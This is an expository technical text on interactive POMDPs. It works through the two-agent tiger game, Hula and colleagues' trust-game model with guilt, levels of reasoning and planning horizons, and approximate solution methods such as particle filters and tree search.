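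If only one round remains and the agent thinks the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). This exceeds the −1 for listening only when p is above 0.9. Likewise, opening the left door is better than listening only when the probability that the tiger is on the right is above 0.9.

When a second agent joins the game, *i*'s rewards still depend only on its own action and the tiger's position. *j* matters because it may open a door, which would make everything *i* has heard so far useless. An agent that listens also gets a clue about whether the other agent opened a door: a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. The clue is correct 90% of the time, and each of the two wrong clues has a 5% chance.

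In the example, *i* is a level-1 agent who knows *j*'s frame and how many rounds *j* looks ahead. Agent *i* does not know where the tiger is, but knows that *j* gives each side a probability of 0.5. So *i* starts with two interactive states, tiger left and tiger right, each with probability 0.5 and each paired with the same belief for *j*. Agent *i* listens and then updates as follows.

For *j*, opening a door at even odds is worth −45, so *i* predicts that *j* listens. Since neither agent opens a door, the tiger stays where it is. *j* hears a growl from the left or the right, which moves its probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85 or 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, *j* hears it there with probability 0.85. *i* therefore assigns probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the tiger being on the left and *j* having heard correctly, and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the tiger being on the left and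 *j* having misheard. The same two probabilities apply if the tiger is on the right.

Agent *i* now hears a growl from the left and no creak. The growl has probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. Hearing no creak has probability 0.9 in every case, because *i* is already sure that *j* listened, so this factor cancels out.

| Tiger | *j*'s probability for the left | Predicted | Chance of a left growl | Predicted × growl | New belief |
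|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.36125 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.06375 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.01125 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.06375 | 0.1275 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. *i* is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, as it would be if it were playing alone. The first and third rows add up to a 74.5% chance that *j* also heard a growl from the left. What *i* heard is evidence about what *j* heard because they are listening to the same tiger, even though their hearing errors are independent.

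If *i* listens again and gets the same growl and silence, its probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 97%. After two left growls, *j* would be slightly less sure, at about 95%, because it is a level-0 agent and does not know that *i* only listened. In the paper, level-0 agents assume that each door opens with a fixed probability of 0.1 in every round, so *j* allows for the possibility that the tiger moved between the growls. *i* can take this into account, and can calculate from the four rows above a 70% chance that *j* has heard two left growls. In that case, *j* would open the right door if the next round were the last.

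### What the better model is worth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this agent with one that treats *j* as fixed noise that listens with probability 0.8 and opens each door with probability 0.1. These probabilities are a fair summary of a single round. In a last round, *j* would open a door only if its belief were above 0.9 or below 0.1. If *i* considers every value of *j*'s belief from 0 to 1 equally likely, each of those ranges has probability 0.1.

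With one round to play, an I-POMDP agent *i* and an agent that treats *j* as noise expect the same reward for any belief about the tiger. With two rounds, the I-POMDP agent expects more because it knows that *j* is more cautious when another round is still to come, and opens a door only if it is about 95.5% sure where the tiger is. From three rounds on, *i* also benefits from tracking *j*'s beliefs. In one example, *i* starts out knowing nothing about *j*'s beliefs, listens, and hears a growl from the left but no creak from either door. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that *j* will listen in the next round with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025 and open the left with probability 0.009. In the noise model, the probability that *j* listens stays at 0.8.

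The figure of 0.966 is probably too high. It appears to assume that *j*'s possible beliefs remain evenly spread after *j* hears a growl, but Bayes' rule shifts them towards 0 and 1. To open a door in the second round, *j* must have been between about 86% and 95.5% sure of one side and then heard a growl from that side. The chance of this is roughly one in ten, so *j* listens with a probability of about 0.90. That is still a better forecast than 0.8, but by a smaller margin.

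Better forecasts change what *i* does. With three rounds left, the agent with the noise model opens a door at once if it is at least 95.5% sure where the tiger is, while the I-POMDP agent waits until it is 97.1% sure. The I-POMDP agent gains more from waiting because it considers *j* less likely to move the tiger in the meantime. It also uses creaks to predict what *j* will do. If *i* is fairly confident that the tiger is on the left and then hears a creak, *j* has probably opened a door and moved the tiger, and now knows too little to open another in the next two rounds. Two growls from the right are then enough for *i* to open the left door, even though it originally believed the tiger was there.

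The paper shows the gain only as curves, but the game's tables allow a rough estimate. At even odds with three rounds left, an agent with the noise model expects a total of about 1.03, and an agent that is really alone expects 2.72. The I-POMDP agent's expected total lies between these, so the gain is at most about 1.7.

Each agent forecasts these values using its own model of *j*, so they do not show what the two agents would earn against the same partner. At even odds, the noise agent plans to listen twice and open a door only if both growls come from the same side, which would also be sensible against the real *j*. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the noise agent's more pessimistic expectations rather than worse decisions. A fairer test would play both plans against the same *j* and compare the rewards.

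### Properties that carry over from POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that finitely nested I-POMDPs keep the main properties that make POMDPs manageable. For example, *i* can still plan from its current belief, which now covers both the world and the model of *j*, without storing its past actions and observations.

The value of a belief b is the most that *i* can expect to earn from it:

U(b) = max over aᵢ of { Σ b(is) · ERᵢ(is, aᵢ) + γ · Σ Pr(oᵢ | aᵢ, b) · U(b′) }

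ERᵢ is *i*'s expected reward in the current round, averaged over the actions *i* predicts for *j*. The second sum covers the observations *i* might make, each leading to an updated belief b′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula defines U in terms of itself. Value iteration solves it by starting from any bounded guess for U, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess.

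This procedure always approaches the same answer, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. To bring the error below ε, the number of passes has to be

N = ⌈ log(R_max / (ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ) ⌉

where R_max is the upper bound on rewards and the brackets mean rounding up. With R_max = 100, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gives 88 passes. Adding a partner to the state does not increase this number, although it makes each pass far more expensive.

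The value function is also piecewise linear and convex for any finite number of rounds. A plan that fixes *i*'s actions for every sequence of observations has an expected reward in each interactive state. The plan's value is the average of these rewards weighted by *i*'s belief, so plotting it against the belief gives a straight line. *i* chooses the best plan for its belief, so the value function follows whichever line is highest. In the last round of the tiger game there are three lines, one for opening each door and one for listening, and the listening line crosses the other two at beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9.

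An algorithm can therefore store a finite set of plans instead of a value for every possible belief. In an I-POMDP, however, each plan needs a value for every combination of world state and partner model. Even the small tiger game has infinitely many combinations, because *j*'s belief can be any number between 0 and 1.

### The cost of solving the model

If *i* considers only M models of its partner at each level, solving an I-POMDP of level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, because each model at one level requires solving M models at the level below. With ten models at each of three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs.

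Solving a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. Over an infinite horizon, solving a POMDP exactly is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Both results also apply to I-POMDPs. Value iteration still converges over an infinite horizon, but it only approaches the optimal values.

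Beliefs can also be hard to write down. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger, that spread probability over the possible values of *j*'s number. A level-2 belief spreads probability over all the curves *j* might hold, and a curve may need any number of parameters to describe. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that a computable belief nested two or more levels deep always leaves some lower-level beliefs without a probability. A modeller going beyond level 1 has to decide in advance which of the partner's beliefs to consider, and in practice also relies on approximate methods.

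### Why best response instead of equilibrium

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give two reasons for not using equilibria to choose an agent's actions. A game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, as in the two-round chain-store game. And an equilibrium strategy is a good choice only if the partner plays the matching one, so it doesn't help an agent that has reason to expect something else. An I-POMDP agent doesn't need its partner to play a matching strategy, because it forms a belief about the partner and chooses the best response to the actions it expects.

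Real investors seem to bring their own priors, and an I-POMDP lets each investor plan from his own prior, whether or not the trustee guesses it correctly. *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts* (Doshi, 2012) presents decentralised POMDPs as a complementary framework. They are for agents that form a team and share one reward.

In an equilibrium, each player's plan is the best reply to what the other actually does, whereas an I-POMDP agent's plan is the best reply to what it expects the other to do, and that expectation may be wrong. If two level-1 agents meet, each takes the other for a level-0 agent or a simple mechanism, and both are mistaken. More evidence may not help, because neither agent considers the possibility that its partner is level-1. An agent at any finite level may likewise fail to predict a partner who reasons further than it does.

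Adding levels does not remove the problem. An agent with no limit on levels would need a complete model of a partner who may have a complete model of that agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such a model to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, where self-reference also rules out a complete answer. They leave open when, if ever, agents who plan this way would reach an equilibrium.

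The modeller also has to choose a prior over the partner's models, and this choice is as free as the one that worried Kreps and Wilson in reputation games. A researcher will predict steady investment if level-1 investors are given a high prior on tit-for-tat trustees, but almost none if they are given a high prior on selfish trustees. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention one possible rule, basing the prior on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a model's behaviour), but they had not worked it out.

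## The repeated trust game written as an interactive POMDP

To apply an I-POMDP to the repeated trust game, a modeller has to decide what the players want, which kinds of partner they consider possible and how far ahead they plan. Ray and colleagues made a first set of choices in 2008. Xiang, Ray and colleagues simplified the preferences in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (2012), and Hula and colleagues revised the model again in 2015. In every version, players can differ in how much they dislike ending up ahead of their partner, and each has to infer the strength of this dislike from how the other plays.

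Since both players see every amount sent and returned, the only hidden part of the interactive state is the model of the partner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi let an agent assign probabilities to partners with different preferences, beliefs and levels of reasoning. Hula and colleagues let players be uncertain only about how much the partner dislikes being ahead. Their players assume that the partner reasons exactly one level below them and plans equally far ahead.

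Hula and colleagues also reduce the number of moves. Under the full rules, a round can end in 651 ways, because the investor can choose from 21 investments and the trustee from up to 61 returns. They round investments to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 units, and returns to nothing, a sixth, a third, a half or two-thirds of the tripled sum. This leaves 21 outcomes per round.

### What guilt does to each player

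The players' preferences come from a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If player *i* receives x units and player *j* receives y, the round is worth to *i*

U = x − e · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0)

The envy parameter e is the weight *i* puts against being behind, and the guilt parameter g is the weight against being ahead. Xiang and colleagues drop envy because it has little to explain when most investors send more than half their money and trustees most often split the tripled sum evenly. Hula and colleagues also drop it. They don't claim that guilt is the only possible reason for fair behaviour, but it accounts for the many trustees who return an even split in the tenth round, when they have nothing left to gain.

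Each unit the trustee returns costs her one unit and narrows the gap between the players' payoffs by two, so while she is ahead, returning a unit changes her utility by 2g − 1. If g is above one half, she wants to return money until the two are level, even in the last round. If g is below one half, she wants to keep everything unless returning some will benefit her later. Once the two are level, each further unit she returns lowers her utility by one, whatever her g.

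Ray and colleagues simulate a purely selfish investor and a trustee whose g is either below this threshold (0.3) or above it (0.7). Hula and colleagues give each player one of three values of g: 0 ("greedy"), 0.4 ("pragmatic") or 1 ("guilty"). A pragmatic trustee slightly prefers to keep the money, because returning 10 units while she is ahead lowers her utility by 2.

Guilt makes the investor more generous. If he keeps all 20 units, he is ahead by 20, and each unit he sends costs him one but narrows the gap by four. Any investor with g above one quarter therefore prefers sending 5 units to sending none, even to a trustee who is certain to keep them, because that leaves each player with 15. In this model, an investment of 5 is therefore not evidence of trust. If the trustee considers only the present round, her reply to it gives no information about her guilt either, because the two players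 are already level and all three types have the same reason to keep the money.

### Noisy choice and limited foresight

Players choose by a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a) = exp(λ · Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · Q(b))

Q(a) is the value of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and λ is the choice precision. Hula and colleagues set λ to 1/3, so an action worth 3 units more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Softmax gives every type some chance of making every move, so an unexpected return cannot make the belief update fail, although it can in the original I-POMDP.

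The value Q(a) is the utility a player expects in the present round plus the utility expected in later rounds, up to the planning horizon. A player with horizon 0 considers only the present round. Hula and colleagues use horizons of 0, 2 and 7, without discounting later rounds, and find that play with horizon 7 is almost identical to play with horizon 9. They describe the earlier models as planning only two rounds ahead, but Ray and colleagues write that the players in their model look to the end of the game, with random sampling from the fourth stage onwards.

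Horizon and noise are somewhat linked. An investor expects about 18 units from the present round and about 18 more from each further round he considers. Hula and colleagues say they use a low precision because these growing totals would otherwise make choices nearly deterministic. Since they use the same λ for every horizon, a player who looks seven rounds ahead may also choose more consistently than one who looks two rounds ahead, so some of the apparent benefit of foresight may come from making fewer errors.

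### Levels, and why some of them act alike

The idea of stopping after a few levels comes from cognitive hierarchy theory. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), players at step 0 choose at random. A player at step k believes that everyone else is at a lower step, and correctly guesses how common each lower step is. Players' steps follow a Poisson distribution, and an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

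Their main example is a contest in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Step-0 players average 50, so a step-1 player picks 33. If the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, a step-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1, and picks 27. In equilibrium everyone picks zero, but in experiments the average is typically between 20 and 35.

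The trust-game models use a narrower rule, in which a level-k player is certain that the partner is at level k − 1. Under this rule, a step-2 player in the number contest would pick 22. Camerer and colleagues report that the rule fits the data about as well as theirs, but object that it makes players' beliefs about others less accurate the more steps they take. In the trust game, a level-2 investor assigns zero probability to the trustee being naive, so he treats every trustee, even one who is simply fair, as someone who may be trying to influence him.

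The papers also start counting at different points.

| Work | Lowest level | Next level up |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues | Step 0 chooses at random | Step 1 gives the best reply to random play |
| Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi | Level 0 plans, but treats the partner as noise | Level 1 models a level-0 partner |
| Ray and colleagues | Level 0 learns about the partner's type in a simple way | Level 1 solves a level-0 partner's decision problem |
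| Xiang and colleagues | Level 0 judges the partner's type without simulating the partner's play | Level 1 simulates a level-0 partner |
| Hula and colleagues | Level −1 considers one round and never revises its beliefs | Level 0 learns the guilt of a level −1 partner |

Hula and colleagues' level 0 is therefore closer to level 1 in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's hierarchy than to level 0, and it is far more sophisticated than Camerer and colleagues' step 0. The average of 1.5 steps is a reason to keep the hierarchy short, but it does not determine which of these levels should be assigned to real trust-game players.

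On their own scale, Hula and colleagues prove that several levels produce identical behaviour. The proof starts with a level-0 trustee:

1. She believes that the investor is at level −1 and never learns, so nothing she returns can change what he sends later. She gains nothing by planning. Knowing his guilt wouldn't help her either, because he has already invested when she chooses. She therefore acts like a level −1 trustee.
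2. A level-0 investor expects a level −1 trustee, and a level-1 investor expects a level-0 trustee. Since these trustees act alike, so do the two investors.
3. A level-1 trustee expects a level-0 investor, and a level-2 trustee expects a level-1 investor. Since these investors act alike, so do the two trustees.

The pattern continues at higher levels, so investors change their behaviour only at even levels and trustees only at odd ones. Hula and colleagues simulate investors at levels 0 and 2 and trustees at levels 0 and 1.

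Ray and colleagues had nevertheless reported large differences between level-0 and level-1 investors. Hula and colleagues say that the earlier work had not recognised the equivalence, and that some of the differences it found between levels came only from the numerical method. Papers also define level 0 differently. According to Hula and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues' level-0 investors do not learn, so they really do differ from level-1 investors who learn. The level numbers of simulated players are therefore meaningful only within each paper.

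### One round in numbers

Suppose the investor sends all 20 units and the trustee returns 30 of the 60 she receives. She considers only this round and has a choice precision of 1/3, as Hula and colleagues' level-0 investor expects. The table gives the value of each return to each type and the probability that the type chooses it.

| Return | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with | g = 0 | g = 0.4 | g = 1 |
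|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 (0.96) | 36 (0.52) | 0 (0.00004) |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 (0.03) | 34 (0.27) | 10 (0.001) |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 (0.001) | 32 (0.14) | 20 (0.03) |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 (0.00004) | 30 (0.07) | 30 (0.93) |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 (0.000002) | 20 (0.003) | 20 (0.03) |

Returning 30 has the same value for all three types, because both players end with the same amount and guilt doesn't lower the trustee's utility. The types differ in how they value the alternatives. By returning 30 instead of keeping everything, a greedy trustee gives up 30 units of utility and a pragmatic one gives up 6, while a guilty one does best by splitting evenly.

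If the investor initially considers the three types equally likely, then after a single even split Bayes' rule gives g = 1 a probability of 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.07 + 0.00004), or about 0.93.

Hula and colleagues use an approximation, taken from Xiang and colleagues, that updates beliefs more slowly than exact Bayes. Each type starts with a count of 1. After each return, the investor adds to every type's count the probability that this type would have made that return, and his belief in a type is its share of the total. After the even split, the counts are 1.00004, 1.07 and 1.93, which gives g = 1 a probability of only 0.48. Statisticians normally use such counts to estimate how common each type is in a population from repeated draws. The trustee's guilt is drawn once and stays fixed, so exact Bayes multiplies the evidence from different rounds instead of adding it.

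The following table continues the example for an investor who keeps sending all 20 units.

| What the trustee has done | Belief in g = 1, exact Bayes | Belief in g = 1, counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% |
| One even split | 93% | 48% |
| One even split, then kept everything | 0.1% | 35% |
| Five even splits | over 99.99% | 71% |
| Five even splits, then kept everything | 97% | 60% |

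Trust grows slowly under the counting rule. Before the first round, a selfish investor who sends all 20 units can expect about 12.7 back. After one even split, he expects 28.4 if he uses exact Bayes, so he should invest again. With the counting rule he expects 16.6, less than the 20 he could keep. He needs to see three even splits before a full investment looks profitable on the next round alone. His belief can never rise above 93%, the level exact Bayes reaches after one even split, no matter how many he sees.

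The slower rule also makes the investor more forgiving early in the game. Under exact Bayes, one betrayal after one even split nearly rules out a guilty trustee, while under the counting rule it only takes the investor back to roughly where he started. Hula and colleagues observe that their simulated players don't cut their investments at once after a few poor returns, and attribute this to Bayesian updating, but much of this patience probably comes from the approximation. After five even splits, however, the counting investor reacts more to a betrayal, because an investor using exact Bayes treats it as a guilty trustee's slip.

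The counting rule also gives little weight to any return that is rare for every type, so a run of even splits convinces this investor more than one very large return does. If the trustee had returned 40 instead of 30, exact Bayes would again have put g = 1 at 93%, but the counting rule would have raised it only from 33% to 34%.

### Play that guilt alone can explain

A guilty trustee splits evenly after a full investment without planning or thinking about the investor's beliefs. But her guilt is not enough to build trust from a low start, because she has no reason to reward an investment of 5. Ray and colleagues find that level-0 investors and level-0 trustees do not form trust. A level-0 trustee with a g of 0.7 returns about as much as the investor sent, which gives him no profit, and one with a g of 0.3 returns nothing.

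The investor's own guilt also matters. In Hula and colleagues' simulations, greedy level-0 investors send very little, even to a level-1 trustee who tries to win them over, and cooperation repeatedly breaks down. These investors come to believe that the trustee is guilty, but this belief doesn't change what they do. Hula and colleagues remark that greedy players hardly seem to care about their partner's type.

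There may be a simpler reason. In the one-round calculation, a greedy investor gains from sending everything only if he is at least 62% sure that the trustee is guilty, with the rest of his belief split evenly between the other two types. Under the counting rule, he reaches that level only after three even splits. He can therefore believe that guilt is the most likely explanation of her behaviour and still be right, given his own preferences, to keep his money. A guilty investor has less to lose by investing, because keeping all 20 units has no value for him.

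### Coaxing and suspicion

Coaxing means returning more than the fair split to draw larger investments later. It requires both nesting and planning. A level-0 trustee who looks seven rounds ahead has no reason to coax, because she believes the investor's behaviour is fixed. A level-1 trustee knows the investor learns from her returns, but if she considers only the present round, she gains nothing by improving his opinion of her.

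In Ray and colleagues' example game, the trustee's first return of 30 on an investment of 15 raises the investor's belief that she is cooperative from 0.5 to about 0.75. Both players are at level 1, and the trustee's g is only 0.3. Her return leaves the investor with 35 units and her with 15. The simulation also tracks what she thinks he believes. After the first round, she considers it most likely that he takes her for the more guilty type, so she can tell that the return has raised his belief that she is cooperative.

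After the investor stops sending large amounts, the trustee tries to coax him again in rounds five and seven. Ray and colleagues call this "reciprocal give and take" and find it characteristic of pairs at level 1. Between two level-0 players, a very low return on a large investment permanently ends trust.

Over many simulated games, their level-1 and level-2 trustees return between one and a half and two times what the investor sent in the first round, whatever their type. A trustee with a g of 0.3 then defects towards the end. The first return is therefore much weaker evidence about a trustee's guilt when she is capable of strategy, but it still persuades a level-0 investor to send more.

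A trustee may also coax the investor for the benefit of both players. In one of Hula and colleagues' simulations, a guilty level-1 trustee plays a pragmatic level-0 investor, both with horizon 7. She returns much more than a guilty level-0 trustee would, and he responds by investing more. Her first moves look much like those of a trustee who intends to exploit him later.

Hula and colleagues test how well investors can tell guilty trustees from pragmatic ones by pairing a guilty investor with a pragmatic level-1 trustee. Both players again have a horizon of 7, and only the investor's level changes. The level-0 investor believes until near the end that the trustee is guilty, and she exploits him. The level-2 investor never works out whether she is guilty or pragmatic, but he begins to reduce his investments soon after she turns greedy, so he loses less.

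Nesting explains this difference. The level-0 investor assumes that the trustee considers only the present round, so he takes a generous return as strong evidence of guilt. The level-2 investor knows that a pragmatic trustee would also be generous early in the game, so he learns less from it. Investors in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium also allow for selfish trustees who imitate honest ones. Their beliefs are correct on average, whereas a level-0 investor overestimates the guilt of every trustee who coaxes.

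The level-2 investor's caution has a drawback that does not show up in this test. The model makes him certain from the start that the trustee is strategic, so if he met a guilty level-0 trustee, he would discount her fair returns without good reason.

Investors at higher levels do not always earn more. In Ray and colleagues' simulations, level-1 investors earn the most with a cooperative trustee and level-0 investors earn the least. Level-2 investors offer less and react less to what their partner does. Strategic investors in general can repair trust after a trustee's mistake, but for the same reason they are more likely to keep investing when the trustee does not reciprocate.

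### How long a strategy lasts

Two guilty players, a level-2 investor and a level-1 trustee, build strong cooperation whether their horizons are 2 or 7. With the longer horizon they reach it sooner, and across 60 simulated games they earn significantly more. Each ends up with the right belief about the other's guilt. Their play resembles tit-for-tat, but their cooperation survives a poor move more easily because the partner may respond by coaxing rather than retaliating.

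The far-sighted investor still reduces his investments towards the end. He thinks the trustee is probably guilty but could be pragmatic, and a pragmatic trustee would have little reason to repay in the last rounds. So even when both players are guilty and cooperate throughout, doubt about the trustee's type reduces what they earn at the end.

A pragmatic trustee's horizon determines how long she can keep up a deception. A level-1 trustee with horizon 2 understands that good returns raise later investments, but she counts only the next two rounds of benefit. She therefore exploits the investor too early and builds significantly less trust than a trustee with horizon 7. Hula and colleagues describe this failure to carry through a sensible strategy as impulsive. In their example, the guilty level-0 investor also has a horizon of 2.

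A short-sighted trustee also affects how a far-sighted investor plays. When the trustee has a horizon of 2, an investor with horizon 7 gains nothing over an investor with horizon 2, and their choices are hard to tell apart. Trustees are much less sensitive to an impulsive investor, because they mostly react to what the investor has just sent.

The most surprising simulation pairs a guilty level-2 investor with a planning horizon of 2 and a pragmatic level-1 trustee with a horizon of 7. The investor's higher level of reasoning should let him recognise the trustee's deception, yet she exploits him for almost the whole game. An investor with the same level and guilt but a horizon of 7 stayed cautious against the same trustee. Hula and colleagues conclude that insufficient planning can cancel the advantage of sophisticated thinking about others.

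The investor's mistaken assumption about the trustee's horizon could explain the result just as well as his own short horizon. Every player in the model assumes that the partner plans exactly as far ahead as he does, so an investor with horizon 2 expects a pragmatic trustee to turn greedy early. When she keeps repaying, he takes it as a sign of guilt. The simulation changes the investor's horizon and his assumption about the trustee's horizon together. Separating their effects would require letting an investor with horizon 2 consider that the trustee might plan further ahead.

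The model does not allow this, because players infer only their partner's guilt. Hula and colleagues regard this as an important gap, but say that inferring the partner's level and horizon as well would make the computation radically harder, and suggest looking for a simpler game in which to try it. They also consider replacing the hierarchy with a separate hidden state for each combination of preferences and sophistication. This could in principle reproduce the same behaviour, but they prefer levels because a modeller can specify simple preferences at the bottom and see what each added layer of reasoning does.

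The players also lack moods, so a poor return changes only what a simulated investor believes about the trustee. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to include irritation in either player and an investor's aversion to the risk of relying on another person. An irritated investor might withhold money from a trustee he still believes to be prone to guilt, whereas in the 2015 model only greed or planning could explain this.

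## Algorithms for planning with nested beliefs

Planning with an I-POMDP takes an investor a lot of computation for three reasons. He has to solve a separate planning problem for each of the huge number of beliefs the trustee might hold. The number of ways the game can unfold multiplies with every round he looks ahead. And if the trustee models him in turn, solving each of her planning problems requires solving another one level down. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Interactive POMDP Lite*, call these the curses of dimensionality, history and nested reasoning, and note that the third makes the other two worse.

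Even Hula and colleagues' simplified trust game, with 21 outcomes per round, has about 17 trillion possible ten-round histories. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute in general, so every practical method either is approximate or relies on assumptions about the partner.

### Fewer models of the partner

The interactive particle filter, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz developed, replaces a belief over infinitely many interactive states with a finite list of guesses called particles. Each particle pairs one state of the world with one complete model of the partner. If 30% of the particles have the tiger on the left, the agent gives that position a probability of 30%. One update has five steps:

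1. For each particle, solve the partner's planning problem and draw one of the partner's best actions.
2. Draw the next state of the world, given both agents' actions.
3. For each observation the partner might make, create a copy of the particle in which the partner has revised its belief to match. If that belief is itself a list of particles, this step runs the whole procedure again one level down.
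4. Weight each copy by the probability of the partner's observation times the probability of what the agent itself observed.
5. Draw a new list of the original length from the copies, with chances proportional to their weights.

Suppose agent *i* uses 100 particles to repeat the earlier tiger update, in which it hears a growl from the left. Step 3 doubles these to 200, because *j* may have heard a growl from either side. After weighting and redrawing, *i* can expect about 72 particles with the tiger on the left and *j* having heard it there, 13 with the tiger on the left and *j* having misheard, 13 with the tiger on the right and *j* having heard correctly, and 2 with the tiger on the right and *j* having misheard. These numbers match the exact update to the nearest particle.

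With only ten particles, the last group would disappear about 80% of the time. Such losses matter most when the hidden quantity never changes. Suppose an investor uses twelve particles, four for each of the three guilt types. After one even split, exact Bayesian updating gives the pragmatic type a probability of 7%, so there is a 42% chance that none of the twelve new particles is pragmatic. If that happens, later evidence cannot bring the type back, and the investor will interpret any betrayal as a guilty trustee's mistake. With 120 particles, the chance of losing the type is well below one in a thousand.

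In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's error bound, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so halving the error takes four times as many particles. In their tests on the tiger game with a horizon of two rounds, the worst plan made with 100 particles earned 5.61 points less than the optimal plan, while the worst made with 1,000 matched it. The bound was much looser, allowing losses of up to 64.73 points with 100 particles and 41.53 with 1,000.

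The error bound also covers only level-1 agents, whose partner treats them as noise. At higher levels, a small error in the partner's approximate belief can change the action the agent predicts, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found no useful bound on the resulting error. With 100 particles per belief, a level-2 agent may still have to solve 10,000 models, and a level-3 agent a million. They suggest using fewer particles for deeper beliefs, which probably have less influence on the best action.

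Another way to save work is to merge partner models that predict the same behaviour. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz took this approach in *Exact Solutions of Interactive POMDPs Using Behavioral Equivalence* (2006). In the last round of the tiger game, *j* has only three actions, so its infinitely many possible beliefs fall into three groups. *i* can treat each group as a single model without loss, as long as its rewards depend on *j*'s actions and not on *j*'s beliefs.

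Merging models saves less when more rounds remain, because models in the same group must also predict the same later actions. Two beliefs that both make *j* listen now may lead to different actions after the next growl. Exact merging also works badly with the softmax rule in the trust-game models. A slight change in a player's belief usually changes the probability of each action slightly, so two different beliefs rarely predict exactly the same behaviour. A modeller would therefore have to merge models that are only nearly alike. Hula and colleagues proved that some neighbouring levels act identically, a rare case where exact merging is possible despite softmax.

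### Looking further ahead

The particle filter does little to slow the growth in the number of possible histories. In the tiger game, an agent has three actions and six possible observations, which gives 18 possible beliefs after one round and more than 100,000 after four. On a 2 GHz Pentium IV, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's program took 1.4 seconds to plan two rounds, 1 minute 44 seconds for three and 19 minutes for four, and it ran out of memory at five. An older method, which used a fixed grid of beliefs, took 38 seconds for two rounds and over 11 minutes for three, and ran out of memory at four.

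Sampling observations made it possible to plan further ahead. At each point in the plan, the program draws a few of the observations the agent expects and ignores the rest. This cut the planning time for four rounds to under three minutes and made seven rounds possible in about twelve minutes. But the plan may leave out unlikely events, which in a trust game could include a betrayal by a trustee who has always repaid.

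Sampling also helps less when the problem has few possible observations. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz tried it on a reconnaissance problem for an unmanned aircraft, with 36 states, five actions and three observations. It saved little time when planning two or three rounds ahead, and planning four rounds ahead took two hours.

Point-based value iteration instead limits how many plans the program stores. In the last round of the tiger game there are three plans, one for each action. A two-round plan consists of a first action and one of those three plans for each of the six observations, so there are 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 of them. The same rule gives about 3 × 10²⁰ three-round plans. Most are never the best choice, but it is impractical to generate them all before discarding any.

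A point-based method chooses a set of beliefs in advance and keeps only the best plan for each, so with 100 beliefs it stores at most 100 plans per round. A plan's value changes linearly with the belief, so a plan that is best at one belief is usually still good at nearby ones. The stored plans may be poor at beliefs far from any in the set.

Doshi and Perez adapted this method to I-POMDPs in 2008. Each plan still needs a value for every interactive state, so they restrict the partner to a finite set of starting beliefs and the beliefs it could reach from them. In one of Hoang and Low's tests, with ten states, three actions and eight observations, this produced 66,110 interactive states for a horizon of two rounds and 1,587,010 for three, at which point the program ran out of memory. Each extra round multiplies the number by about 24, because the partner's three actions and eight observations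 combine in 24 ways. The set must also include the partner's true starting belief, which the agent often has no way of knowing.

### Tree search in the trust game

An investor in the middle of a game does not need a plan for every belief, only a good next move. Hula and colleagues compute one by adapting partially observable Monte Carlo planning, a tree-search method for single-agent POMDPs. The program simulates the rest of the game thousands of times and builds a tree of the histories it has visited. For an investor, each simulation works as follows:

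1. Draw a type for the trustee from his current belief, and treat it as the truth until this simulation ends.
2. Play forward through the histories already in the tree. A rule that favours promising and little-tried investments chooses his moves, and the trustee's model supplies her replies.
3. On reaching a new history, add it to the tree and estimate the value of the remaining rounds with a cruder simulation, in which he acts as a level −1 player and mostly picks what looks best for the current round.
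4. Go back along the path and update the average value of each action with the total it led to.

The rule in step 2 gives action a at history h the score

Q(a, h) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

where Q is the average value so far, N(h) is how often the program has visited the history and N(h, a) is how often it has tried the action there. Hula and colleagues set c to 25. After 1,000 visits, an investment tried ten times gets a bonus of about 21 units, while one tried 500 times gets about 3. The standard version always takes the action with the highest score. Hula and colleagues use the scores in a softmax rule instead, because they want to model people, whose choices are noisy.

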